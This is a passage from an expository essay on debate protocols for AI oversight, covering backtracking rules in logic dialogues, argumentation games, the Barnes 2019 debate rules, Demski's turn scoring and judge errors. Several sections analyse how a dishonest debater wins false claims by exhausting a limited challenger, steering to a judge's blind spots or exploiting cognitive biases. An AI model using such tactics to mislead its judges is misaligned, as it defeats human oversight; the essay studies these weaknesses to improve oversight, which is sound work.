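2. It returns and changes the value at place 0 to 0.
3. If the challenger refutes this function too, the defender returns and changes place 1 to 0, then place 2, and so on.

After $n$ changes, the function is 0 at places 0 to $n-1$ and 1 from place $n$ onwards. The challenger can refute the claim only by naming place $n$ or a later one. If the challenger names an earlier place, the defender wins by choosing $y=n$.

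The challenger's reply to the function that is 0 everywhere shows why it must eventually name an earlier place. Suppose the challenger looks up the first 100 values and names place 7. After 100 changes, the defender's function has the same first 100 values, so the challenger again names place 7. The defender then points to place 100 and wins. *On the Computational Content of the Axiom of Choice* (Berardi, Bezem and Coquand, 1998) uses the same kind of argument to show that no continuous procedure can find, for every function, a program that computes it.

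The requirement to reply to every function rules out searching for the first value other than 0. That search would refute every function the defender uses here, but it would never end on the function that is 0 everywhere.

The challenger is on the honest side in this debate, but it loses because it must choose $x$ immediately. If it could also return, it could start with $x=0$. If $f(0)$ is not 0, the attempt has failed. Otherwise, the defender has to name a $y$ where $f$ is not 0, and the challenger can return and choose that $y$ as its $x$. Returns would also let the challenger win in the Ackermann example, by naming increasingly large numbers until one exceeds $A(x)$.

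Coquand concludes that a debater with more resources, such as computing power, can lead the other to believe something false. Soloviev adds that unequal rules are easy to control, but unequal computing power is harder to detect and measure. In these two examples, the challenger's limits do harm only because the rules are also unequal.

The judge makes no mistakes in either example. $1{,}000{,}000\le A(4)$ is true, and the last function is indeed 0 at place 7 and nonzero at place 100. A win establishes that a final statement like these is true and that this particular challenger did not refute the last attempt. In the minimum game, only the winning defender's example could be wrong, but against a limited challenger the sentence itself can be false.

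### Who is to blame for an endless debate?

If both debaters may return, a debate can go on forever. Coquand shows this by letting the two strategies from Berardi's example play each other:

| Move | Debater | What the debater names | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender | the function that is 1 everywhere | |
| 2 | Challenger | $x=0$ | Challenger |
| 3 | Defender | the function with place 0 changed to 0 | |
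| 4 | Challenger | $x=0$ | |
| 5 | Defender | $y=1$ | Defender |
| 6 | Challenger | $x=1$, after returning | Challenger |
| 7 | Defender | the function with places 0 and 1 changed to 0 | |
| 8 | Challenger | $x=0$ | |
| 9 | Defender | $y=2$ | Defender |
| 10 | Challenger | $x=2$, after returning | Challenger |

Move 11 is another new function, and the debate continues this way forever. Coquand reports a theorem, also noticed by Berardi, that lets us blame exactly one player for any endless debate. We divide the debate into consecutive blocks, each ending with a reply to its first move. Here the starting position is a block of its own, followed by moves 1–2, 3–6, 7–10 and so on. Only one such division covers the whole debate, and the same player always makes the last move of a block. We blame the other player, who has to start afresh each time. In this debate the defender is to blame, as we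 would hope, because the claim is false.

Under another rule, which Berardi gives for debates with single-level returns, a player who returns to the same position infinitely often loses. If both players do this, the one who keeps returning to the earlier position loses. The defender here loses under this rule too, because the defender keeps going back to the start, while the challenger returns only once for each function.

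A judge cannot wait for an infinite debate to finish, and a round limit may change the result. The defender is ahead if this debate stops after move 9, and the challenger is ahead if it stops after move 10, so the outcome depends on who moves last.

Round limits work better when they match the structure of the argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a protocol with one round for each step of a computation. In each round, the defender estimates the probability that the next bit is 1, and the challenger accepts the estimate or objects. The first objection ends the debate, and the judge checks the disputed estimate. If the challenger never objects, the defender wins. This limit cannot cut off an argument halfway, but a challenger who misses a false estimate cannot go back to it later.

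### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the challenger refutes each attempt to defend a false claim with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The defender wins if any attempt survives, so with $k$ attempts it wins with probability $1-0.9^k$. This is 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten.

An honest defender may be right about the claim but often choose a bad line of argument. Suppose 30% of its attempts are sound and impossible to refute, and the challenger refutes each of the rest with probability 0.9. The defender then wins each attempt with probability 0.37, and wins at least one of $k$ attempts with probability $1-0.63^k$. The last column assumes that half of all claims are true.

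| Attempts | False claim wins | True claim wins | Winning claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 37% | 79% |
| 2 | 19% | 60% | 76% |
| 4 | 34% | 84% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 99% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | nearly 100% | 53% |

The first few returns help the honest defender a lot, but later ones mostly help the dishonest defender. If accepting a false claim is as bad as accepting a true one is good, the best number of attempts is four. If it is twice as bad, the best number is two. If it is four times as bad, it is better to reject every claim without a debate.

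Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in code written by AI models. The models wrote programs until one passed a set of tests, but some faulty programs also passed. With a penalty for each faulty program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and could be zero if the penalty was larger than the benefit of a correct program. This is partly because problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and models are more likely to write faulty programs that pass when the problem is hard.

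It is a strong assumption that attempts are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) instead models repeated checks by the same verifier as correlated. In the extreme case, the challenger can never refute 10% of false claims and always refutes the others, so false claims win 10% of the time however many attempts the defender gets. But a defender can learn where the challenger is weak, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In the Ackermann example, the defender of the false claim is certain to succeed eventually.

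### Limits, charges and returns for both sides

Any limit that forces every debate to end removes the defender's guaranteed win in the Ackermann example. Under such a limit, any strategy for the defender loses after finitely many moves to a challenger who always replies with $A(x)+1$. A primitive recursive program can store the challenger's replies from that debate in a table and repeat them, so it also beats that strategy. This protection is modest, because a challenger without the right table can still lose. For example, the challenger who replied with $10^{x+2}$ would lose under any limit that allows four returns.

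Limits on going back also put the honest side at a disadvantage. *Parallelism and Adaptivity in Student-Teacher Witnessing* (Ježil and Tsintsilidas, 2026) studies a game between a student with limited computing time and an all-knowing teacher. The student proposes an answer, the teacher gives a counterexample if it is wrong, and the student tries again. An honest defender with a limited number of returns is in much the same position as the student.

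An earlier theorem by Krajíček, Pudlák and Sgall shows that allowing one more round lets students solve strictly more problems. It applies when the limit on rounds grows with the size of the problem, but more slowly than the size itself, and it assumes that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, even with a hint for each input length. Ježil and Tsintsilidas prove that the student cannot always make up for a missing round by proposing many answers at once. In those cases, the student needs to see the counterexample before choosing the next answer.

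The number of returns can be limited without being fixed in advance. *Games with backtracking options corresponding to the ordinal analysis of PA* (Ken, 2024) uses a clock that falls every round, including rounds in which a player goes back. We can think of the clock as holding large and small units. A player may exchange a large unit for any number of small ones but can never exchange them back, so the game must end, although nobody can say beforehand how soon. A clock like this would suit the minimum example, where no fixed limit works for every function. The defender could look up $f(0)$, find that it is 10, and exchange one large unit for ten returns.

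Another option is to deduct points for each return. In the illustration, suppose a win earns 1 point and each return deducts 0.2. Before the penalty, another attempt would earn the dishonest defender only 0.1 points on average, so it stops after the first and wins 10% of the time. The honest defender's next attempt would earn 0.37, so it keeps going until it wins. If debaters know their chances, a penalty separates honest defenders from dishonest ones better than any limit on attempts.

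The same penalty would be too high for an honest defender who is sure to win but needs 1,000 returns. It also gives the challenger a reason to drag out the debate, because the challenger gains whatever the defender loses. In the minimum game, the challenger could gain from every return by always pointing to the next smaller value.

Letting the challenger go back too makes the rules equal. Berardi explains that any defender's strategy that wins against challengers who cannot go back can be converted into one that wins against challengers who can. An honest defender with such a strategy can therefore still win. The strategies for the two false claims can't be converted this way, because they beat only limited challengers.

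In the illustration, a second independent try at each refutation raises the challenger's success rate from 90% to 99%. With ten attempts, the false claim then wins about 10% of the time instead of 65%, while the true claim still wins about 97% of the time. This makes the debate longer, and it may need a rule to handle endless play.

Permission to go back helps a challenger only if the challenger has a better argument to make, so it won't help one that can't find the flaw at all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes debates in which a dishonest debater, using little computation, forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem in order to win.

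## How do rules against returning to earlier replies work in logic dialogues and argument games?

In the debates so far, a judge checks the last statement against the facts. Logicians have designed dialogues in which nobody checks facts, and a single rule about returning to earlier replies decides which laws of logic the defender can uphold. Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed these dialogues to explain logical words by how people attack and defend statements containing them.

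### Lorenzen's dialogues

The defender opens by stating a sentence. The debaters then take turns, and each move either attacks something the other debater has stated or answers an attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives the following rules, which are the same for both debaters:

| Statement | How to attack it | How to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | ask for one part, chosen by the attacker | state that part |
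| A or B | ask for a part | state either part |
| if A, then B | state A | state B |
| not A | state A | no answer is possible |
| every $x$ satisfies A | name an object | state A for that object |
| some $x$ satisfies A | ask for an example | state A for any object |

The choices at "and", "or", "every" and "some" work as in the evaluation game, but a debater who attacks an "if" or a "not" must also make a statement, which the other debater can then attack or use.

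The defender often needs to use it, because the defender may make a basic statement, one without logical words, only if the challenger has already made the same statement. The challenger may make any basic statement. A player with no legal move on their turn loses.

In a dialogue about the sentence "if p and q, then p", the challenger attacks by stating "p and q". The defender cannot answer with p until the challenger has stated it, so it attacks "p and q" and asks for the left part. The challenger has to state p. The defender then repeats it and wins, because the challenger has no moves left.

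The last rule concerns which attacks a debater may still answer, and it comes in two versions. Under the strict version, a debater may answer an attack only once, and only while it is the latest unanswered one. Under the liberal version, a debater may answer an earlier attack again, up to a limit they chose at the start. (Both versions also limit how often a debater may attack the same statement, so every dialogue ends.)

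### Playing "p or not p" twice

Suppose the defender has chosen a limit of two.

| Move | Debater | Strict rule | Liberal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender | "p or not p" | "p or not p" |
| 2 | Challenger | asks for a part | asks for a part |
| 3 | Defender | "not p" | "not p" |
| 4 | Challenger | "p" | "p" |
| 5 | Defender | no legal move | answers move 2 again, with "p" |

At move 3 the defender has to say "not p", because it can't say "p" until the challenger has. The challenger attacks "not p" at move 4 by stating p, which allows the defender to say "p" too. Under the liberal rule, the defender then wins by going back to the attack at move 2 and answering "p". Under the strict rule, the defender can answer only the latest attack, which is now move 4, and it loses because an attack on a "not" has no answer.

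The defender of the halting sentence used the same trick when it said "never halts" and switched after hearing the challenger's number. In that game, the judge confirmed the final claim by running the program, but here nobody has checked p. The defender may use p only because the challenger said it, and the challenger said it only to attack "not p".

The strict rule gives intuitionistic logic, in which proving "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B. The liberal rule gives classical logic, in which "p or not p" always holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter Felscher proved in 1985 that the defender has a winning strategy under the strict rule exactly when the sentence is provable in intuitionistic logic, and Nicolas Clerbout proved the classical counterpart in 2014. Both logics use the same table of attacks and answers, so "or" and "not" mean the same under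 either rule, and a defender who returns to an earlier reply does not change their meaning.

The strict rule bans second answers but allows repeated attacks, so a defender who cannot win "p or not p" can still win the weaker claim "not not (p or not p)", which means in effect that nobody can consistently deny "p or not p". The challenger attacks the weaker claim with "not (p or not p)". The defender attacks that by stating "p or not p", and the debate continues as before until the challenger has stated p. The defender then attacks "not (p or not p)" a second time, again by stating "p or not p". When the challenger asks for one of the two parts, the defender may answer with p, because this request is the latest attack.

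### A valid sentence and a true one

Losing one of these dialogues is not evidence that a claim is false. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4 or 2 + 2 = 5" is true, and its defender wins the evaluation game by choosing the first part. The same defender loses Lorenzen's game, because the defender may state neither part until the challenger does, and the challenger never has to. Only the form "p or q" matters in this game, and that form is true for some choices of p and q and false for others. Under the liberal rule, the defender has a winning strategy only if the sentence is valid, meaning that it is true whether its basic statements are true or false.

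Winning a single dialogue doesn't show that a sentence is valid either. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the defender states "p and (if p, then p)". The defender wins if the challenger asks for the right part, but is stuck immediately if the challenger asks for the left. A defender can also lose a dialogue about a valid sentence, such as "(p and q) or (if p, then p)". A defender who chooses the left part loses under the strict rule, but under the liberal rule can return and choose the right part.

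### Arguments that attack each other

Most disagreements are not about logical form. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed treating arguments as points in a graph, with an arrow from one argument to another if the first attacks the second. What the arguments say is left out of the model. Consider five of them:

- C: Go to Bali, because it is warm.
- B: You can't go to Bali, because your passport won't arrive in time.
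- A: Expedited service takes only two weeks.
- G: Ann is reliable, and she says that Bob is lying.
- H: Bob is reliable, and he says that Ann is lying.

A attacks B, B attacks C, and G and H attack each other.

Two common standards for accepting an argument are grounded and credulous acceptance. Under grounded acceptance, we first accept the arguments that nothing attacks. We then reject everything they attack, accept any argument whose attackers we have all rejected, and repeat until nothing changes. This accepts A, rejects B, accepts C, and leaves G and H undecided. Credulous acceptance requires only that the argument belong to some defensible position, which is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack all their attackers. G alone is such a set, and so is H alone, so both are credulously acceptable.

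Frtús (2014), in *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics*, distinguishes sceptical from credulous reasoning using complete positions, which are defensible positions that include every argument they defend. A sceptic accepts the arguments that belong to all of them, and a credulous reasoner accepts those that belong to at least one. The complete positions in our graph are {A, C}, {A, C, G} and {A, C, H}. The sceptic therefore accepts only A and C, which is also the grounded result.

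Each standard has its own game, and in both the debaters attack each other's arguments until one cannot move. Suppose the defender opens with G, the challenger replies with H, and the defender's only reply is G again.

| | May the defender repeat? | May the challenger repeat? | Who wins on G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded game | no | yes | Challenger |
| Credulous game | yes | no | Defender |

The defender would not win the grounded game even without the ban on repeating. G and H would alternate forever, and the defender wins only if the challenger runs out of moves. Prakken (2001) points out in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* that forbidding only the defender to repeat does not change which arguments it can establish, because the challenger can reply to a repeated argument as it did the first time. The defender wins the credulous game because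 the challenger may not use H again.

Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, explains why, under the credulous standard, it is reasonable to bar the challenger but not the defender from repeating moves. The challenger asks on what grounds the defender rejects H, and asking again after the defender has answered achieves nothing. The defender does need to repeat itself, because one argument may answer several questions.

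The defender must not contradict itself, though. Caminada gives an example with three arguments in a circle, where C attacks D, D attacks E and E attacks C. (These letters are separate from the ones above.) The defender claims E, the challenger raises D, and the defender rejects D because of C. The challenger then points out that E attacks C, so the defender loses because its original claim undermines its own reply.

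The credulous standard is weak for supervising AI systems. One debater can win by defending Ann's word and another by defending Bob's, so training on this game would reward either answer, although at most one of them is right.

### Starting again after a bad choice

Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, give rules for returning to earlier arguments in a credulous game. Debaters normally attack the opponent's latest argument. If the challenger cannot, it may back up to the most recent earlier argument that it can attack in a new way. The defender stays committed to every argument it has used so far. If it has no reply, it may retract and the dispute restarts from the original claim, but it may not rely on the failed combination of arguments again.

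In one of their examples, $y$ and $z$ attack a claim $x$. Both $u$ and $v$ attack $y$, $w$ attacks $z$, and $v$ and $w$ attack each other.

1. The challenger attacks $x$ with $y$.
2. The defender replies with $v$.
3. The challenger has no attack on $v$, so it backs up and attacks $x$ with $z$.
4. The defender needs $w$, but $w$ conflicts with $v$. It retracts.
5. The challenger attacks with $y$ again.
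6. This time the defender replies with $u$.
7. The challenger backs up and attacks with $z$.
8. The defender replies with $w$ and wins.

A defender who chose $u$ straight away would have won in four moves. If retraction were forbidden, the defender would have lost the debate by choosing $v$, even though the claim was defensible.

Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that, with these moves, how well the debaters play has no effect on who wins. If the claim is credulously acceptable, the defender wins every finished dispute; otherwise the challenger does. Each retraction rules out only a combination that is indefensible, so a defender who argues badly for an acceptable claim takes longer to win but still wins.

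They also prove that the shortest successful defence takes exactly two moves for each further argument the claim needs. In the example, $x$ needs $u$ and $w$, so its shortest successful defence takes four moves.

Refuting a bad claim can take far longer. Suppose the defender claims that some choice of true or false for $y$ and $z$ satisfies all four of these conditions: "$y$ or $z$", "$y$ or not $z$", "not $y$ or $z$", and "not $y$ or not $z$". No choice does. In the dispute, the challenger names a condition and the defender satisfies it by fixing a value. One run goes like this:

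- For "$y$ or $z$", the defender makes $y$ true. For "not $y$ or $z$", it makes $z$ true. It then has no reply to "not $y$ or not $z$", so it retracts the combination.
- For "$y$ or $z$", it makes $z$ true. "$y$ or not $z$" would now require $y$ to be true as well, which has already failed. It retracts making $z$ true.
- For "$y$ or $z$", it makes $y$ true. "Not $y$ or $z$" would require $z$ to be true, which has also failed. It retracts making $y$ true.
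- It has no reply left to "$y$ or $z$" and loses, after 15 moves.

With larger collections of conditions, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of arguments, even if the challenger plays as well as possible. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove this by converting any such dispute into a logical proof, of roughly the same length, that the conditions conflict. This proof cannot use lemmas, and Alasdair Urquhart had shown that some formulas have short proofs with lemmas but only exponentially long ones without them. Letting the defender retract to a point partway through the dispute, instead of to the beginning, would not remove the exponential growth, because each attempt is already short and the growth comes from the number of attempts.

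A ban on retraction would limit the dispute to a single attempt, so the defender of a good claim would have to find the right combination in advance. This can be very hard, because deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete. Grounded acceptance is much easier to compute, because the procedure of accepting and rejecting arguments needs at most one round per argument. A no-return rule therefore handicaps an honest defender with limited computing power much more in the credulous game than in the grounded one.

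### One reply or several

So far, both debaters could see the whole graph from the start. In a real debate, new information comes up along the way, and Prakken shows that restrictions on returning that do no harm on a fixed graph can then make the wrong side win. He compares three kinds of protocol:

- In a unique-response dispute, a debater may reply to each of the opponent's arguments only once.
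- In a backtracking dispute, a debater may try a different reply, but only to an argument in the current line of debate. Lines that the debaters have left stay closed.
- In a liberal dispute, a debater may go back to any earlier argument, provided that the move changes whether the original claim currently stands.

Unique-response disputes are quick and push debaters to use their strongest arguments first, but "mistakes can be fatal", and a challenger can also lose without making one. In one of Prakken's examples, which I have simplified and put into medical terms, the defender infers a condition from a symptom and names a disease as the cause. The challenger names a different disease. The defender then produces a finding that rules out the challenger's disease but is also evidence that the patient never had the condition. That finding is a good objection to the defender's first argument,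 but the challenger has already used its only reply to that argument, so the defender wins.

Backtracking disputes can fail an honest defender instead. Here is another of Prakken's examples, with invented witnesses:

1. The defender claims that a car is safe.
2. The challenger cites a newspaper report of a fault.
3. The defender cites a mechanic who says the report is wrong.
4. The challenger cites an inspector who says the mechanic never looked at the car.
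5. The defender drops the mechanic, returns to the newspaper report, and cites the inspector against it, because the inspector also says the newspaper confused two models.
6. The challenger reveals that the inspector took bribes.

The bribes discredit the only objection to the mechanic, so the defender should now win by going back to move 3. But it has left that line, and the protocol doesn't let it return. The same difficulty arose with the "bounded or unbounded" sentence in Coquand's game, where the defender had to reopen a claim it had abandoned.

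Prakken proves that liberal disputes avoid both problems. If the defender wins, its claim follows from what the debaters have said, taking the objections into account. Once this is true of the claim, the defender can win any continuation that adds no new information. However, liberal disputes are less focused, because the debaters may jump between lines of argument.

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) adds moves for asking why, conceding and retracting. A debater who concedes or retracts surrenders on that point and may not take the surrender back. Prakken uses an example to show why debaters need several replies. Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga objects that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then objects that the car's top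 speed is very high. A single-reply rule would bar this second objection, because she had already used her one reply on the newspaper reports.

Permission to return to an earlier reply may not be enough if abandoned claims still count as commitments. In another example from the same paper, the defender argues for $p$ from $q$ and $r$. Asked why $q$, it gives the reason $s$. Asked why $s$, it returns and supports $q$ with a different reason, $t$. The challenger then argues that $s$ is false and that $r$ must therefore be false too. The defender could rightly reply that, given $t$, the falsity of $s$ is no reason to doubt $r$. But this reply takes "not $s$" as a premise, and the defender is still committed to $s$, so it cannot make the reply if the rules require consistent commitments. If every move must also affect who is ahead, the defender loses, because it cannot withdraw $s$ once $s$ plays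 no part in the case for $p$.

### Concessions that settle a point

The Grounded Discussion Game uses concessions to keep debates short. Caminada, in *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)*, gives it four moves:

| Move | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| "A has to be the case" | Defender | to open, or to attack the argument the challenger has just raised |
| "B can be the case" | Challenger | if B attacks the defender's latest argument that the challenger has not conceded |
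| Concede A | Challenger | after retracting every argument that attacks A |
| Retract B | Challenger | after conceding an argument that attacks B |

Only the challenger retracts in this game, and it retracts objections. It must make each concession or retraction as soon as the rules allow, before the debate can continue. If either debater repeats an argument already used in the first or second kind of move, the game ends and the defender loses.

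In the Bali example, the defender says that C has to be the case. The challenger replies that B, the passport problem, can be the case. The defender answers that A, the expedited service, has to be the case. Nothing attacks A, so the challenger concedes A, retracts B and concedes C, and the defender wins in six moves. If the defender opens with G instead, the challenger raises H and the defender has to repeat G, which ends the game.

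The defender has a winning strategy exactly when its argument is in the grounded set. A single win also proves that the argument is in the set, because the challenger may not concede an argument until it has raised and retracted every objection to it. A won game therefore contains an answer to each objection. In Lorenzen's dialogues, by contrast, the defender can win with an invalid sentence if the challenger plays carelessly.

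A won game takes two moves per argument, one to raise it and one to settle it. Another of Caminada's sample discussions, with nine arguments, takes 18 moves. Older grounded games could take exponentially many moves because players argued the same point again in each branch where it came up. In this game, a challenger who has retracted an objection may not raise it against anything else.

The defender gets only one reply to each objection, so it can still lose a good case by replying with the wrong argument. To avoid this, it can work out the grounded set beforehand and always reply with the argument that entered the set earliest.

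### When nobody supplies the graph

These theorems assume that everyone agrees which arguments attack which. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps this assumption while letting people use ordinary language. A language model translates a user's statements into formal rules, and the user confirms each translation. A conventional program then constructs the arguments, finds the attacks and works out which arguments are acceptable. One of the system's built-in scenarios, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball, has 77 arguments and 24 attacks.

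The guarantee of the Grounded Discussion Game covers only what happens after the translation. As Bowers and colleagues note, the same request can have more than one reasonable formal version, and the model may propose different ones on different runs. Two users could therefore enter the same request and get different winners, even if the program has no errors.

In AI debate, the debaters often disagree about whether an objection defeats an argument, and a fallible judge has to decide. A debater can also change what an argument means between moves, which is impossible when each argument is a fixed node in a graph. Prakken's examples of new information still apply, because they show that a rule allowing one reply per argument can give the win to the wrong side even when the judge makes no mistakes.

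Forced concessions are riskier when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that expedited service is available and makes the challenger concede A. The challenger then has to retract the passport objection and concede that the traveller should go to Bali, although it made no mistake. It also can't raise the objection again, because of the same rule that saves the debaters from arguing a point twice.

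## How do concessions and verdicts limit what a debater can do next?

In the Grounded Discussion Game, a fixed graph determines which objections a debater has to concede. In a debate on an open question, the debaters decide this, and the judge has to work out what their concessions mean. Barnes and colleagues developed rules for such debates in 2019 by having people argue about tricky physics problems. In their early, loosely structured debates, the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions and keep repeating the most appealing part of their case. The later rules narrow the debate each round until it reaches a claim small enough for the judge to decide.

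### The 2019 rules

At the start of each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument for their side at the same time. An argument consists of two to four smaller claims and has to fit in 250 characters.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
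4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, where its author defends it against the debater who made the original claim.

The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches the round limit. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it. Whoever wins this last round wins the debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims nine.

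| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nine primes up to 20 | there are eight |
| 2 | five primes up to 10 | there are four |
| 3 | two primes between 5 and 10 | there is one |

To defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10, the dishonest debater needs three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. This relies on the same ambiguity about endpoints as the count of primes below 14. In cross-examination, the honest debater first asks what "between" means and learns that the range starts after 5, so it attacks the count instead of the addition. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime, and the honest debater wins the debate about all 20 numbers.

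### Objections left behind

Once the debate moves on to one objection, nobody can revive the others. If the honest debater raises three good objections in the first round, only one gets its own round, and losing that round loses the debate. This doesn't hurt a debater who can win on any of the objections, but otherwise the result can depend on who chooses which one comes next.

Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which objection to debate, to make the test harder. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning on each objection, independently of the others, and the dishonest debater can tell which ones it would lose on. An honest debater who raises three objections then has only a 73% chance of winning, because all three would have to hold up. It would have a 90% chance if it raised one objection and left the other errors unmentioned.

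If the honest debater could go back to a second and third objection after losing on the first, it would win 99.9% of the time. But the same rule would let a dishonest debater try three bad objections.

The choice of topic also determines whose argument the debaters explore. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski gives the example of a debater who says that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6. When asked to support that, the debater can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. A judge who can add would reject this immediately, but in an unfamiliar subject a debater could keep such a chain going until the debate reaches its round limit. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested in reply that debaters could explore both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take about twice the resources.

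### What a concession tells the judge

If the debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded in a further round, and that there are no other obvious objections the judge would accept. They also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both debaters accept, including a conceded point, counts as true and gives the judge a new premise.

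Barnes and colleagues doubt that concessions should be read this way, because a debater may have tactical reasons to concede. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and the dishonest debater raises an objection that the judge has only a 20% chance of accepting. If the honest debater challenges the objection, the whole debate could depend on it, leaving the honest debater an 80% chance of winning. If conceding would leave an 85% chance, conceding is the better tactic. The judge then treats the objection as probably valid, and the dishonest debater's chance of winning rises from 10% to 15%.

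A debater that only says true things can't concede an objection it knows is false. It has to challenge the objection, and it loses five percentage points by doing so. Changing the judge's instructions doesn't easily solve the problem, because the right way to interpret a concession depends on when debaters concede, and that depends on how the judge interprets concessions.

### Scoring every turn

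When a debate has a single verdict at the end, a debater who is about to lose has no reason to admit it. Demski proposed reducing the penalty for conceding by having the judge score every turn. After each turn, the judge considers whether it rebuts the previous one, assuming that nobody will rebut it. A rebuttal that seems decisive earns one point and takes two from the other debater. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing earns nothing. The debate may stop at random after any turn.

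In Demski's example, someone has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it:

| Turn | What the debater says | First debater's total | Second debater's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First: buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second: your next apartment may not allow pets, so buy donuts for your colleagues | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | First: a friend would take the kitten, and your colleagues avoid donuts | −1 | −1 |
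| 4 | Second: concedes | −1 | −1 |

The penalty is two points because a penalty of one would make lying worthwhile. Suppose a debater has run out of true replies, and the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn. A convincing lie earns one point immediately, and if the debate continues, the opponent rebuts it. With a one-point penalty, the lie gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so it beats conceding. With a two-point penalty, it loses 0.8 points on average. Points lost earlier don't affect this comparison, so a debater who has already lied has no extra reason to keep lying.

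Shah objected that a verdict at the end already rewards honesty. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a good rebuttal, so an honest debater can always answer a dishonest one. If the dishonest debater runs out of convincing replies before the debate ends, the honest debater has the last word and wins. Demski replied that a losing debater might always find something convincing to say. That debater would then have an even chance of speaking last, which is better than conceding and losing for certain.

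But if that is possible, turn-by-turn scoring doesn't help either. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie. The second earns a point by exposing it, but then loses two if the first finds a convincing false reply. If $q$ is the probability of such a reply, exposing the lie is worth $1-2q$ points on average. When $q$ is above one half, the second debater does better to concede and leave the lie unchallenged. Shah argued that if every honest argument has a convincing false rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions can make honesty the only stable way to play.

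Demski accepted this and added a note to the post conceding that it gives little reason to prefer the new scoring. Demski would still rather assume that false rebuttals exist but are harder to find during training than true ones. If so, a verdict at the end may work well enough.

Shah also worried that the new rules make debate less powerful. Demski's judge evaluates each statement on its merits and does not accept claims about huge computations just because nobody has refuted them. Demski's argument therefore covers only questions in NP, where the judge can check a proposed answer. It uses the extra turns to correct the judge's mistakes. Demski suggested that letting the judge start smaller debates to help evaluate a statement might recover some of the lost power.

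Barnes also objected that debaters may collude when one side's gain is no longer the other's loss. Demski thought this unlikely if training rewards each turn separately, because a debater then gains nothing from future favours.

### When the judge makes a rare mistake

The theorem that the honest side can win requires the judge to be right about every final claim the opponent can reach. Suppose a true claim rests on 1,000 smaller true claims, and the judge would wrongly reject each of them independently with probability 0.001. A challenger who picks a claim at random wins 0.1% of the time, but a challenger who knows which claims the judge would reject wins whenever there is at least one. The probability of that is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. With 10,000 claims, it rises above 99.99%.

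The honest debater can protect itself if it has more than one argument for a claim. Suppose it has two arguments for each of the 1,000 claims, and the judge would wrongly reject each argument with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The challenger knows which arguments the judge would wrongly reject, and still chooses which claim to challenge.

| Honest debater's position | Challenger wins |
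|---|---|
| one argument for each claim | 63% |
| two arguments, no returns, doesn't know the blind spots | 43% |
| two arguments, one return, doesn't know the blind spots | 0.1% |
| two arguments, no returns, knows the blind spots | 0.1% |

Here, being allowed to go back helps the honest debater as much as knowing exactly where the judge goes wrong, because if the judge rejects one argument, the debater can try the other. But a dishonest debater can use the same permission to search for a false claim that the judge will accept.

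*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. To find weak spots, the researchers used an AI judge to screen debates containing rhetorical tricks, and kept only those in which the trick moved its verdict towards the intended side. A debater trained to win could learn to do a similar search.

### Do appeals help?

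Appeals work well against mistakes that are pure chance. If a judge gets every claim wrong 10% of the time, at random, an opponent gains nothing by steering, because no claim is more promising than another. Suppose we take three independent verdicts and go with the majority. The majority is wrong if exactly two verdicts are wrong or all three are, which has a probability of

$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

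The error falls from 10% to 2.8%. But some claims may mislead every judge. In the table below, each judge is still wrong 10% of the time overall, and their errors on other claims are independent.

| Claims that mislead every judge | One verdict | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 8% | 10% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

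Even these figures depend on claims coming up at random. An opponent who can steer the debate to a claim that misleads every judge also wins every appeal.

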